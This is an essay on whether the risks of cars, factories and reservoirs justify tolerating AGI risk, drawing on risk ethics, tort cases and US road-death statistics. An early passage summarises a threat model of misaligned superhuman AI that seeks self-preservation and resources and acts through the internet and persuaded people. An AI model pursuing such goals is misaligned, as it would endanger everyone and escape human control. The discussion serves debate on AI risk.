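# Driving and industrial hazards as analogies for tolerable AGI risk

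## What makes an imposed risk acceptable: four features

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Several companies are trying to build one, and some researchers, including employees of those companies, think the attempt could kill everyone. A common reply is that cars kill people outside them, factories leak and power stations can fail, yet hardly anybody proposes to do without them. On this view, the danger from AGI is one more imposed risk, meaning a chance of harm that one party creates for others who have not agreed to it. Lawyers and philosophers have argued for decades about when such a risk is acceptable, and their answers offer a way to test the comparison.

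Critics of AGI most fear a permanent loss of control. Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, bases the case for this fear on three claims: a machine could far exceed humans in the abilities that matter for taking over the world; such a machine could exist before long; and unless its makers align its goals closely with human values, it may form quite different goals and put them ahead of human welfare. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that keeps itself running and gathers resources, so even a goal that isn't hostile could have lethal results. A system without robots could still act over the internet and through people it had persuaded to help. Häggström considers the claim about timing the most open to reasonable dispute. Some people in the industry share this fear. Carl Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*,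 reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 10%. Franzen worries more about people who would use AI to oppress and kill others.

### The argument from accepted risks

The comparison with cars gets much of its force from describing the car only by its harms. In *The Car Was Sold as Freedom. AI Was Sold With a Warning*, the engineer Nate Wittasek (2026) imagines pitching an invention that kills about 39,000 Americans a year, about 7,000 of them pedestrians. He writes that anyone would refuse it, yet it is already parked outside. He credits the idea to the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who used to offer first-year law students a gift from a malevolent god: a more pleasant life for all, in exchange for a thousand young lives a year, picked at random. Nearly all the students turned it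 down, and Calabresi then asked them how the gift differed from the automobile.

Applied to AGI, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. Society accepts cars, factories and power stations, although they kill people who never agreed to the danger.
2. Society is right to accept them.
3. The development of AGI is like them in the respects that make them acceptable.
4. So society would be right to accept the development of AGI.

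The quick version skips from step 1 to step 4. It needs step 2 because people tolerate many things they shouldn't, and one of Calabresi's students could have answered that the car was a bad bargain too. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson makes the same distinction between the risk levels people accept and those that are acceptable in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004).

The argument depends mostly on step 3, the claim that the two risks are relevantly alike. An example from Häggström shows why the argument needs this step. A family is in a taxi when a canal bridge ahead begins to lift, and the driver offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The passengers have already accepted the ordinary dangers of a ride in the same car with the same driver, yet they can consistently refuse the jump. Accepting one dangerous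 ride does not commit them to accepting every other. Anyone who argues from cars to AGI therefore has to say what makes the risk from cars acceptable, and then show that the risk from AGI shares that feature.

### Why no society can forbid all imposed risk

If people have a right not to be killed, they may also have a right not to be put at risk of death. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small a chance of a rights-violating harm would itself violate the right. If any chance did, driving through a town would wrong everybody who lives there, because it very slightly raises the chance that the driver will kill one of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) points out that such a strict right would make human society impossible.

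Consent does not determine which imposed risks are acceptable. If every exposed person had to agree, one resident could veto a neighbour's car and the neighbour could veto the resident's coal stove, and the result would be what Hansson calls "a society of stalemates". Some philosophers ask instead what people would agree to if they did not know their own place in society. John Rawls thought they would choose the society whose worst position was as good as possible. John Harsanyi thought they would choose the one with the highest expected well-being. These two societies would permit different risks, and the idea of agreement alone does not show which is preferable.

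The obvious repair is a cut-off probability below which the right lapses. Nozick objected that the tradition of rights he had in mind treats the theft of even a single pin as a violation. Because that tradition has no lower limit for small certain harms, it provides no basis for setting one for small chances of large harms. A limit of one in a million may well be sensible, but it has to be justified by something other than the right itself.

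Klaus Steigleder (2012) argues in *Risk and Rights* that everyone has a right that others not expose them to a risk of serious harm without sufficient reason, and that everyone also has, within limits, a right to act in ways that put others at some risk. Hansson calls the problem of deciding which reasons are sufficient the exemption problem. He starts from a right not to be put at risk by others and looks for the conditions that override it. He insists that they override the right without cancelling it, so the person exposed may still be owed duties.

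Professional risk analysts consider a risk acceptable if its total benefits exceed its total expected harm. Hansson's counterexample is a gas leak in a chemical factory. The managers can send in the only available repairman, who would have a 0.9 chance of dying, or vent the gas over 10,000 neighbours, who would each have a 0.001 chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if they send the repairman and 10 if they vent the gas, so by this standard they should send him. Hansson argues that a rational person could refuse to send him, because the standard doesn't account for how much danger one person would bear. He doesn't claim that sending him would be wrong.

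### Fletcher on reciprocity

In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, the law professor George Fletcher (1972) approaches the problem through tort law, which determines when someone who injures another must pay. Under his "paradigm of reciprocity", victims have a right to compensation if the risk that injured them was nonreciprocal, meaning "greater in degree and different in order" from those they imposed on the injurer. If two parties endanger each other to roughly the same degree, the risk is reciprocal and each bears their own losses. The rule rests on the principle that everyone has a right to as much security as is compatible with the same security for everyone else. Mutually imposed risks are consistent with this principle, so people must bear these background risks without compensation as part of living together. Ordinary motorists impose background risks on one another, whereas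 the owner of a reservoir above a neighbour's mine and the pilot above a stranger's house impose nonreciprocal risks.

Fletcher measured reciprocity against a particular community of risk-takers. Keeping a dog is reciprocal within a neighbourhood, because most households contain pets, children or friends who pose some small danger to the neighbours. Bringing an unruly horse into the city exceeds that common level of risk. Normal driving is reciprocal among normal drivers, but a negligent driver imposes more risk than the others do. Reciprocity therefore covers both negligence and strict liability, the duty to pay for harm caused even when reasonable care was taken. The benefits of the activity do not affect whether the victim has a claim. Excuses are considered afterwards, so a person who acted under compulsion, or who could not have known of the danger, may not have to pay, though the victim's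 claim still stands in principle.

Fletcher contrasted this with the "paradigm of reasonableness", which weighs costs against benefits and which he thought dominated American courts. Under Judge Learned Hand's earlier formula for that test, omitting a precaution is negligent if B < PL, where B is the burden of taking it, P is the probability of an accident and L is the resulting loss. If a safeguard costs $1,000 and would remove a one-in-a-hundred chance of a $50,000 loss, PL is $500, so omitting the safeguard is reasonable and the victim bears the loss.

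Under both the reasonableness test and the reciprocity test, two careful drivers who collide owe each other nothing, though for different reasons. The tests give different results when a useful activity endangers outsiders. Fletcher's example is a streetcar company that knows its cars occasionally jump the tracks and could prevent this only by raising fares substantially. The reasonableness test treats the accidents as background risk, since the public gains more from cheap fares than it loses from the accidents. Under reciprocity, an injured bystander has a claim because they posed no comparable danger in return. Fletcher wondered why the passengers should prosper at the expense of innocent victims.

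Fletcher's theory, however, is about when victims are owed compensation, whereas the argument about AGI is about whether anyone may impose the risk. He explicitly denied that a breach of equal security entitles the victim to have the activity stopped, because society may need to distribute risk unequally and damages make up for it. But if an accident killed everyone, nobody would be left to pay or receive damages, so the theory's usual justification for allowing a one-sided risk would not apply.

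### Hansson on equitable systems of risk

Hansson's own answer, which he first proposed in 2003, is a rule about permission that he reaches by revising simpler ones. The first, which the encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* calls the collectivist principle, is that a greater benefit to anybody justifies a risk. Its fault is that it allows one person to suffer for another's gain. The individualist principle requires that the benefit go to the person exposed. That would stop all road traffic, because a stranger's journey does not benefit the pedestrian it endangers.

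Hansson's middle position starts with exchange. If everyone may drive, each person puts up with the danger from other drivers and gets the use of a car in return. This reasoning permits only like-for-like exchanges, but modern life also depends on less direct exchanges. Suppose a woman lives beside a factory whose product she never buys, but buys the product of a distant factory. Someone living beside that distant factory uses what the first one makes. Each bears a small risk for the other's benefit. To permit such indirect exchanges, Hansson requires only that the exposure be part of a social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage.

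A society could have a lower class that does all the dangerous work and lives only marginally better than it would outside society. This system would work slightly to that class's advantage but still seem unjust. Hansson's final rule therefore permits exposing a person to a risk only as part of "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage". The word "equitable" adds the requirement of a fair share, which matters because almost any arrangement leaves people better off than they would be outside society. Hansson offered the rule as a preliminary proposal and did not say how to measure a fair share.

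Hansson's rule also shifts the burden of proof. Someone who wants to impose a risk on Ms Smith has to show why it is acceptable that she bears it, whereas ordinary risk analysis requires them to show that the risk is worth taking overall.

### Objections to reciprocity

Fletcher himself raised the difficulty that risks can offset each other only if they are of the same kind. He had no test for this and relied on judgement and metaphor. The risks from a dog and a cat presumably cancel out, but it is less clear whether those from a car and a bicycle do, or those from one man playing baseball in the street and another hunting quail in the woods behind his house.

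Heidi Hurd (2003), in *Nonreciprocal Risk Imposition, Unjust Enrichment, and the Foundations of Tort Law*, thinks the admission should have been enough to defeat the theory. She imagines one neighbour who keeps an ocelot, a wildcat that tends to pounce from high places, and another who likes to hang heavy safes over the pavement. The two risks differ in kind if they are described as an animal hazard and a falling object, but they match each other, and the risks from golfers and pigeon keepers, if all are described as "risks from above". No fact about the world determines which description is right. Hurd adds that, if physical events are determined, each has a probability of either zero or one, and a "risk" exists only relative to what somebody knows. Fletcher never specifies whose knowledge counts.

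This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to sort every activity in a neighbourhood, but it matters less when the difference in risk is very large. If risks are described only as the chance of killing the other party, they differ only in degree, and that difference can still be large. Hurd's administrative objection is limited in a similar way. She observes that to find out whether a pit bull makes its owner a net source of danger, a court would also have to tally every hazard next door, such as a tractor that can roll, a pond that can flood and a store of poison. This is a reason not to run a compensation fund on Fletcher's lines, but a much weaker reason not to compare a few very large hazards.

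Hurd's moral objection is more fundamental. She argues that someone who unknowingly walks beneath a hanging safe that never falls is no worse off than someone who took another street, so imposing a risk does not by itself wrong anyone. If the unfairness lay in the unequal risk, as Fletcher holds, people should pay a tax on the risks they create even when nobody gets hurt, which tort law has never required. The legal philosopher Stephen Perry, whose work Steigleder discusses, agrees that a risk is not a harm but holds that imposing one can still infringe a right. Hurd herself grants that a person who takes a bad risk may be culpable even when no harm results, and that the criminal law may punish reckless driving. That concession is enough for a decision that must be made before the outcome is known, because the question then is whether taking the risk would be culpable.

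In *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, Adam Slavny (2014) considers fairness, standing and causation as moral foundations for Fletcher's principle and finds none of them compelling. He then uses a series of cases to argue that two other considerations override nonreciprocity: how far either party could have avoided the risk, and how the benefits of the risky activity are distributed. He concludes that we should drop nonreciprocity as the basis of a duty to compensate. Even if he is right about who should pay, mutual imposition can still be one reason among several for thinking a risk fair, which is roughly its role in Hansson's account.

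### The four features

Between them these theories point to four features that can make an imposed risk acceptable.

- People impose the risk on one another. This is the whole of Fletcher's test. For Hansson it is one way among others in which a system of risks can benefit everybody in it.
- The risk is small for each person. Fletcher gives size no independent role, since he counts the grave dangers among motorists as reciprocal along with the slight ones among ballplayers. The support comes from the problem about rights. *Risk Ethics* observes that driving with a 1 in 10 chance of running over a pedestrian is intuitively unacceptable, while a chance of 1 in 1 billion is acceptable. According to Hansson, the commonest proposals for a limit of concern are a 1 in 100,000 or a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of death, and proposals above 1 in 10,000 are hard to find.
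- People can avoid the risk by moving away. This is the exposed person's half of Slavny's first consideration; the other half is how easily the party creating the risk could have refrained. It also recovers a little of what consent would have provided. Somebody who could leave at small cost, and stays, has had some say in the matter, and no one has needed a veto.
- The benefits reach those exposed. Hansson's rule requires this, and Slavny ranks the distribution of benefits above reciprocity. A cost-benefit test counts the benefits without asking who gets them.

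None of these theories requires all four features, and counting how many are present does not show whether a risk is acceptable. The passengers in Häggström's taxi would all gain five minutes and are free to refuse, but the size of the risk alone makes the manoeuvre unacceptable. He would not have objected if the chance of death had been 10⁻³⁰. Where people do not impose the risk on each other, Fletcher requires compensation for the injured, Hansson requires a fair return to everyone exposed, and the cost-benefit analyst requires only a favourable total.

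### Two senses of a "shared" risk

People call a risk "shared" when everybody bears it or when everybody creates it. The two often go together, as they do among drivers on the same road, so the difference is easy to miss. Everybody bears the risk from an asteroid heading for Earth, though nobody creates it. In the taxi, the driver would die with the passengers if the jump failed, but only the driver creates the danger.

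Fletcher counts an activity as reciprocal when each participant "contributes as much to the community of risk as he suffers". A risk that only some people create is not reciprocal, even if they bear it too. Hansson's rule is more permissive. The two factory neighbours create no danger by their own activity. Each lives near one plant and buys from another, and the arrangement is acceptable because both gain. A danger that a few people create and everyone bears could be acceptable for the same reason, provided the gains to each person outweighed it and the shares were fair.

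An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would also kill the people who built the system, so everybody bears the risk. That matters, because the builders face the same danger they impose on others and so have a motive to be careful. But sharing the risk does not mean that everyone helps create it or has a say in it. Häggström remarks that the taxi driver at least asks his passengers, whereas Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has asked few or none of the other eight billion people whose lives are at stake.

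## Driving: a risk that road users impose on one another

Driving is closer than most large hazards to what Fletcher called a reciprocal risk, since most adults in a rich country both drive and are exposed to the risk from other drivers. Defenders of AI development have drawn several different conclusions from the example of driving.

### What Gates, Huang and Decker infer from cars

In his July 2023 essay *The risks of AI are real but manageable*, Bill Gates cited the history of cars to argue that society can manage the dangers of a new technology without banning it. He pointed out that the first crash came soon after the first cars, and that people responded with speed limits, safety standards, driving licences and laws against drunk driving.

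In autumn 2026, Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, argued that a firm that builds an unsafe car shouldn't sell it and that market forces give it a reason not to, according to a summary by a critic who posts on the social network Mastodon as Stefan (2026). Huang made a similar argument about AI in a September 2026 interview with the New York Times podcaster Ezra Klein. *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026) reports that he told AI companies to hold back any product that isn't ready and to shut down if they cannot contain their experiments.

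In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blogger Nicholas Decker argues that people who object to AGI on grounds of rights or duties, whatever its expected benefits, can hardly avoid hypocrisy. A person driving to work may run somebody over, a person chatting to a friend may pass on the flu, and a person playing outside might catch a disease that goes on to wipe out humanity. Since nobody forbids these activities, he reasons, risking other people's deaths is not enough to make an activity wrong. Once objectors argue about how large the risk is, Decker says, they have conceded that only consequences matter.

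The first part of this is sound, as Nozick's example of the driver passing through a town showed. The last step fails, because someone can care about the size of a risk without adding up harms and benefits across the population. Neither Fletcher's test of reciprocity nor Hansson's rule about a fair return involves such a sum. An objector who uses either of them can permit all of Decker's examples, because people drive near one another, infect one another and play outside in much the same way, and can still refuse a risk that people don't impose on one another like this. Decker does shift part of the burden of argument to the objector, who has to say how the commuter differs from the AI company.

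Decker's second argument is that people risk their lives every day for lesser pleasures than the immortality AGI might bring. This is evidence of the risks people will accept for themselves, but it offers little evidence about whether they may impose such risks on an unwilling neighbour.

### Road deaths and the risk to one person

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) counted 39,254 road deaths in 2024. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) puts the 2025 total at 36,640, close to the level before the pandemic. The decline continued in the first half of 2026, with an estimated 16,750 deaths, according to NHTSA's press release *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (November 2026). The World Health Organization estimated 1.19 million road deaths worldwide in 2021, or more than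 3,200 a day.

The individual risk, the yearly chance that one particular person dies, is the number of deaths divided by the population. With 36,640 deaths among 340 million Americans, it is about 1 in 9,300. The table also includes a figure for pedestrians from the Governors Highway Safety Association's *Pedestrian Traffic Fatalities by State* (2026), which is based on preliminary state data.

| Deaths counted | Deaths in the year | Population | Yearly chance per person |
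|---|---|---|---|
| All US road deaths, 2024 | 39,254 | 340 million | 1 in 8,700 |
| All US road deaths, 2025 | 36,640 | 340 million | 1 in 9,300 |
| US pedestrians, 2025 | 6,732 | 340 million | 1 in 50,000 |
| World road deaths, 2021 | 1.19 million | 7.9 billion | 1 in 6,600 |

These are averages over people who drive all day and people who hardly go out. At the 2025 rate, an American's risk of dying on the road over 80 years of life would be about 1 in 115.

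The American figure is slightly above 1 in 10,000, which is not a small risk by the standards of professional risk analysis. Hansson found hardly any proposals for a limit of concern higher than 1 in 10,000. But part of the figure is risk that people take with their own lives, by speeding on an empty road or not wearing a seat belt, and that part is not objectionable under theories of imposed risk. The pedestrian figure, 1 in 50,000, is a better guide to the risk that drivers impose on others. It is about a fifth of the total, but still double 1 in 100,000, the laxer of the two limits that analysts most often propose.

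The risk looks much smaller from behind the wheel. Americans drove about 3,324 billion miles in 2025 on NHTSA's figures, so there was one pedestrian death for roughly every 494 million miles. On that average:

- a ten-mile trip has about a 1 in 49 million chance of killing a pedestrian;
- a year of 10,000 miles has about a 1 in 49,000 chance;
- fifty such years have about a 1 in 1,000 chance.

A sober, attentive driver faces a lower risk than this average, which includes drunk and reckless drivers. Even so, the risk looks negligible per trip and fairly serious over a lifetime. Any claim that driving is a "small" risk should therefore specify the measure, as should claims about the hazards compared with it.

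### Why careful drivers owe each other nothing

Suppose two neighbours both drive carefully, and there is a 1 in 100 chance this year that they collide and one of them, equally likely to be either, suffers $20,000 of injuries. If neither owes the other anything, each expects to lose $100 as a victim. Under strict liability the uninjured driver pays, so each expects to lose $100 as an injurer. The rule makes neither of them safer or richer on average. Fletcher says it replaces the risk of personal loss with the risk of liability, and he sees little sense in that, except that a society might want to spread losses because some careful drivers will be badly hurt and others never hurt at all. Insurance can spread those losses without treating the uninjured driver as having wronged the other.

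US tort law reaches a similar result by different reasoning. The American Law Institute's Restatement of Torts summarizes the case law, and courts often follow it. Its third edition imposes strict liability for an activity that meets two conditions: it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it is not one of "common usage". Blasting with explosives meets both conditions. Driving arguably meets the first but fails the second because so many people drive, so a person injured by a driver ordinarily has to prove negligence.

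Fletcher thought the rule made sense because an activity with few participants is likely to impose risks in only one direction. Common usage is therefore a rough proxy for reciprocity. Courts ask whether people in general drive, not whether the victim does, so a woman who has never owned a car must prove negligence just as a motorist must. The commentary in the third Restatement also extends common usage to electricity lines and gas mains, more because their benefits are shared than because their dangers are. One company may operate them, but they connect to most buildings in the community.

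Even among drivers, the exchange of risks depends on traffic rules. Everyone has a duty to drive safely, but that duty alone doesn't determine which side of the road to use or who goes first at a crossing. Two conscientious drivers who settled these questions separately could easily kill each other. A traffic code turns the general duty into specific duties that drivers owe one another. Once the code exists, people who want to drive safely have to follow it, even where a different rule would have worked as well.

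Reciprocity explains why one driver may not impose more risk than another, but it does not determine how much risk everyone may impose. The risks are mutual whether everyone may drive at 30 miles an hour or at 90, but they are much greater at 90. Choosing between those limits requires weighing the benefits of faster travel against the extra danger. Most traffic codes also let ambulances break the ordinary rules and impose more risk than they face, because they respond to emergencies.

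### People who bear more risk than they create

Pedestrians rarely hurt drivers, though a driver may swerve into a tree to avoid one. NHTSA counted 8,820 people killed outside vehicles in 2023, or 22% of traffic deaths. Most were on foot or on bicycles. Motorcyclists made up another 15%. They endanger others, but much less than car drivers do.

Drivers also impose unequal risks on one another because their vehicles differ in weight. *Quick Facts 2024* reports that of the people who died in crashes involving large trucks in 2024, 17% were in the truck, 70% were in other vehicles, and 12% were on foot, on a bicycle or otherwise outside a vehicle. A trucker and a motorist impose different risks even if both drive perfectly, but the common-usage rule treats those risks as equal.

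Two replies narrow the problem. The first is that people change roles. Drivers also walk, and most of the children whom cars endanger will later drive, so the exchange of risk is more even over a lifetime than on any one day. This reply doesn't apply to a child who dies at six, or to people who will never drive because of poor sight, disability or lack of money. About one in twelve American households has no car.

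Hansson gives the other reply, that the system can work to the advantage of someone who never drives, even though she adds almost nothing to its dangers. She still eats food that came by road, rides the bus and may one day need an ambulance. This is a better justification than reciprocity for exposing her to traffic, but Hansson's rule also requires that the system be equitable. Crashes cost the United States an estimated $340 billion a year, according to *Fatality Facts 2024* from IIHS, the insurers' road safety research body. That is about $1,000 per resident, and the non-driver bears some of it along with her physical risk. Whether she gets a fair share of the benefits in return depends on local conditions such as pavements, crossings, speed limits and bus frequency.

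Compensation could make up part of the difference, and some countries use it that way. Since 1985, France has given injured pedestrians and cyclists a claim against the driver's insurer without proof of fault, unless their own inexcusable conduct was the only cause of the accident. That comes close to applying Fletcher's principle to the road. American pedestrians usually have to show negligence, and first they need to find the driver. Hit-and-run drivers struck 24% of the pedestrians killed in traffic crashes in 2024, according to NHTSA's fact sheet *Pedestrians*.

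People can lower their risk from traffic by moving, but they can hardly escape it, because nearly every home within reach of a job, a school or a hospital has a road outside. Mississippi, with about 2.9 million residents, had an estimated 639 road deaths in 2025, or 1 for every 4,600 residents. Massachusetts, with about 7.1 million, had 352, or 1 for every 20,000. A family that moved from Mississippi to Massachusetts and took on the local average risk would cut its risk by more than three quarters. Refusing to drive removes the danger people pose to others but leaves most of the danger others pose to them.

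Most people drive and so impose risk on one another, but people who don't drive bear that risk without imposing a similar one in return. The benefits of driving reach nearly everyone, though unequally. The yearly risk is not small by regulators' usual standards, and people can reduce it by moving elsewhere but can't escape it. Much of the moral case for ordinary driving therefore rests on people imposing risk on one another and sharing the benefits, and both conditions are weakest for pedestrians.

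### Calabresi's gift and acceptance by habit

Calabresi's students turned down the malevolent god's gift, even though it would kill fewer people than the cars they already accepted. Its thousand deaths a year, spread over today's US population, would be a risk of 1 in 340,000 per person. The risk from cars in 2025 was about 37 times as high.

They could have pointed to three differences. The god picks victims at random, whereas a driver can lower the danger by staying sober and slowing down. The god takes a fixed number of lives, while a society can reduce road deaths and still keep its cars. And whoever accepts the gift gives the god a thousand people in exchange, but nobody who licenses a car wants anyone to die. The third difference is the weakest. US road deaths stayed between 32,744 and 43,230 in every year from 2014 to 2025, so a government that permits another year of driving knows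 that tens of thousands of people will die, though not which ones. The first two are real advantages, but they depend on people acting to reduce the danger. A country that made no effort to reduce its road deaths would be in much the same position as someone who took the gift.

The puzzle shows that people can live contentedly with a risk they would reject if it were proposed to them, so their contentment is poor evidence that they ever judged it worthwhile. It doesn't show that cars are unjustified, since a student could consistently keep the car and accept the gift as well. Wittasek explains that sellers promoted the car by what it offered, and the first American car advertisement, in 1898, told readers to dispense with a horse. The fear came later, from bereaved families, newspapers, judges and insurers. The public never weighed the full toll against the full benefits and then decided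 whether to accept cars.

By the time the toll of driving was clear, people had built their suburbs, shops and jobs around the car, which made giving it up much harder than never starting. That dependence is a reason to keep driving now, but it would not have been a reason to start in 1898, so it doesn't support building a technology that does not yet exist. AI also differs in how early companies warned the public. Wittasek notes that in May 2023 the heads of three of the largest AI companies signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He found no company in the older industries that had begun by warning people about its own product.

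### How cars became safer

Stefan objects to Huang's comparison, arguing that carmakers improved only after decades of lawsuits and legislation, which they resisted. The American record supports most of this.

The courts acted first, beginning with *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Company* (1916), in which a wooden wheel collapsed and injured the car's owner. Buick had sold the car to a dealer, and under the older rule a manufacturer generally owed a duty of care only to its direct customer. New York's highest court held that Buick owed that duty to the people who would foreseeably use the car. Manufacturers still argued that they had no duty to protect people in crashes that a defect in the car hadn't caused. A federal appeals court rejected this argument in *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), after a head-on collision drove a steering column back into the driver's head. The court reasoned that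 because collisions are foreseeable, manufacturers must take reasonable care to design cars that don't make the injuries worse.

Congress had stepped in by then. In 1965 the lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which accused the car industry of neglecting known dangers in favour of styling, and the following year a federal act let the government set safety standards for cars. New cars had to have seat belts from 1968, but airbags took far longer. The government withdrew a rule on automatic crash protection in 1981, and when the Supreme Court overturned that decision two years later, it remarked that the industry had waged the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag. In 1991 Congress passed a law requiring airbags.

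The US road death rate fell 80%, from about 5.5 per 100 million vehicle miles in 1966 to 1.10 in 2025. Regulation doesn't account for all of that fall, because the rate had already been falling for decades before the act, and roads and emergency medicine also improved. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers had responded to safer cars by driving less carefully, which cancelled the gain and shifted some deaths onto pedestrians. Later studies mostly found a smaller effect. NHTSA estimated in 2015 that vehicle safety technology had saved more than 600,000 lives since 1960, including lives saved by equipment that manufacturers fitted before any rule required it.

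That last detail supports Huang's view, as do other examples. Volvo introduced the modern three-point seat belt in 1959 and let its competitors use the design. Once the government and insurers began publishing crash-test results, buyers could compare models, and manufacturers redesigned cars that had scored badly. Market incentives did make cars safer where buyers could see the difference in safety and were the people it protected.

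Carmakers could have an incentive to leave a danger unfixed when buyers couldn't see it. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a California appeals court upheld punitive damages over a Pinto whose fuel tank ruptured when another car hit it from behind. There was evidence that Ford's own tests had revealed the weakness, that a fix would have cost a few dollars per car, and that the company sold the model anyway. Huang's remark is good advice to a carmaker, but it was wrong as a prediction of what Ford would do when it had the choice he describes.

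Huang's position relies on the law as well as the market. In the Klein interview he said that companies that cause damage face civil and perhaps criminal liability, and TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems should shut down* (2026) quotes him as saying that plenty of laws already exist and officials should apply them. He also supported outside safety auditors. Klein raised a letter in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies said that competition makes it hard for any one firm to slow down. Huang replied that nobody is forcing the companies to release untested products.

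This argument is stronger than the one about market forces, because liability did a great deal for car safety. But existing law was repeatedly not enough. MacPherson would have lost in 1916 if the New York court had applied the older rule, and there were no federal design standards to enforce before 1966. Even now, carmakers have less incentive to protect people outside the car, because those people are not their customers. NHTSA did not propose a standard to protect pedestrians' heads from the front of a car until 2024. GHSA found that pedestrian deaths in 2025 were still 5% above their pre-pandemic level, although total road deaths had returned to theirs. NHTSA's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (2026) shows that deaths among people inside passenger vehicles fell by 10% that year, while deaths among cyclists rose by 4%.

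The history fits Gates's version of the comparison better than Huang's, because rules did much of what Gates credits them with. But courts and regulators responded only after a broken wheel, a steering column and a burning fuel tank had each hurt somebody, and their responses protected later drivers. Gates's argument depends on the assumption that people will still be able to learn from the first serious accident with a new technology.

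## Factories and reservoirs: a one-way risk to the neighbours

A chemical works endangers the people who live beside it, but they can hardly endanger it in return. Much of the justification for driving is that drivers impose risks on each other. Without that exchange, any case for accepting the plant must rest on how small the danger is, whether the neighbours can move away, what they gain from the plant and what compensation they receive if it fails. English judges faced a hazard of this kind in the 1860s.

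### The mill owner's reservoir

John Rylands owned a large steam-powered textile mill and wanted more water for it, so he and his partner hired an engineer and a contractor to build a reservoir on nearby land. The site sat above five vertical shafts from an abandoned coal mine, loosely filled with soil and rubbish. In 1860 the water broke through the shafts under its own weight, ran along the old tunnels and flooded a working mine belonging to Thomas Fletcher (no relation to the law professor). *The Floodgates of Strict Liability* (Shugerman, 2000) reports that Fletcher had to abandon the mine for good.

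The engineer and the contractor had noticed the shafts and been careless about them. But the law of the time did not make a client liable for the carelessness of independent contractors, and Rylands had taken no part in the work and knew of no weakness. The first court therefore found that Thomas Fletcher had no claim. An appeal court unanimously disagreed, and the House of Lords dismissed Rylands's further appeal in *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868).

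Lord Cairns reasoned that if water had collected on the land through its ordinary use and then seeped into the mine, the miner would have had to protect himself, for instance by leaving a barrier of coal. But Rylands had put the land to a "non-natural use" by bringing in water for his own purposes, and did so at his own peril. Lord Cranworth added that such a person must pay for the damage "however careful he may have been". The rule allowed a few excuses, such as the victim's own fault or perhaps an act of God. Otherwise, an owner could keep a reservoir on condition that he paid for the damage if water escaped.

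Fletcher finds the judges' reasons incomplete. Water in a household pipe or oil in a furnace tank will also do damage if it escapes, and he doubts that the judges wanted strict liability for those. He thinks Rylands had to pay because he exposed the miners to a danger they weren't used to and did not create themselves. If Rylands had built in "textile country", among other mills, dams and reservoirs, each owner would have threatened the others with flooding. Strict liability would then have done no more than it does between two careful drivers, and Fletcher believes the case would have gone the other way.

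The risk was one-sided because the victim ran a mine, which complicates that hypothetical. Legal Guide's *Dangerous Escapes* places the mill near Ainsworth in Lancashire, the centre of the English cotton industry. Fifty more reservoirs there would have evened out the risk among the mill owners, but a miner underneath would have faced fifty-one of them and still threatened none. Similarly, two chemical plants on a modern industrial estate may endanger each other equally, while the people in the houses across the road endanger neither.

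### The "general good" and the Johnstown flood

Some American courts rejected the English rule. In *Losee v. Buchanan* (1873), a steam boiler exploded because of a manufacturing defect, and New York's highest court refused to make the boiler's owner pay without proof of negligence. In Shugerman's summary, the court reasoned that civilization requires people to give up some rights so that industry, which serves the "general good", can develop. A defender of AGI could use this argument almost unchanged. The argument assumes that the victim's share of the general good makes up for the injury, which is more plausible for a minor loss than for a ruined house or a death.

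Public opinion shifted after a poorly built dam in Pennsylvania gave way in 1889. The flood destroyed the town of Johnstown and killed about 2,000 people. The dam held back a private lake that a club of rich families, including the industrialist Andrew Carnegie's, used for recreation, and the victims had no share in it. Two months later the *American Law Review* urged courts to adopt the rule from *Rylands*. By Shugerman's count, fifteen states and the District of Columbia had firmly adopted it by the early 1910s, nine more leaned that way, and only three consistently refused. New York, New Jersey and Pennsylvania had all reversed their earlier rejections. Shugerman considers urbanization, business cycles and populist politics as explanations, but concludes that the dam failures mattered most.

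English judges instead narrowed the rule during the twentieth century until it had almost disappeared, according to the Estates Gazette. The legal record therefore doesn't show that everyone who creates a one-way risk must pay regardless of fault, and that claim needs a separate argument.

### Keating on who should bear the losses

In *The Idea of Fairness in the Law of Enterprise Liability*, the legal theorist Gregory Keating (1997) takes up the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's observation, made a century earlier, that tort law developed around isolated wrongs such as assaults, but most of the injuries that reach the courts come from railways, factories and other businesses. A business that runs for decades will injure people at a fairly predictable rate even if it takes every reasonable precaution. Its accidents are a by-product of a planned activity, and its managers can treat them as a cost.

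Keating then asks what rule free and equal people would agree on if they each wanted both liberty to act and security from injury. Suppose, using invented figures, that a careful factory sells a million items a year and has one accident every ten years that does $5 million of damage to 20 households. Under a negligence rule, the factory owes nothing because it was careful, and each household loses $250,000. If the factory must pay regardless of fault, it can cover the cost by adding 50 cents to the price of each item. This gives the households much more security and takes very little liberty from the owners and customers. Keating concludes that strict liability is the fairer rule wherever a business can spread its losses over the people who benefit from the risk.

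Keating (2000) states the principle more generally in *Distributive and Corrective Justice in the Tort Law of Accidents*, arguing that people who reap the benefits of a harmful activity should also bear its burdens, and that it is unfair to leave those burdens with strangers. He disagrees here with Fletcher, who thought that spreading losses was a matter of distributing wealth and had no place in a theory of what injurers owe their victims. Keating replies that the duty to bear these burdens still depends on what the business has done, since it chose the activity and keeps the proceeds.

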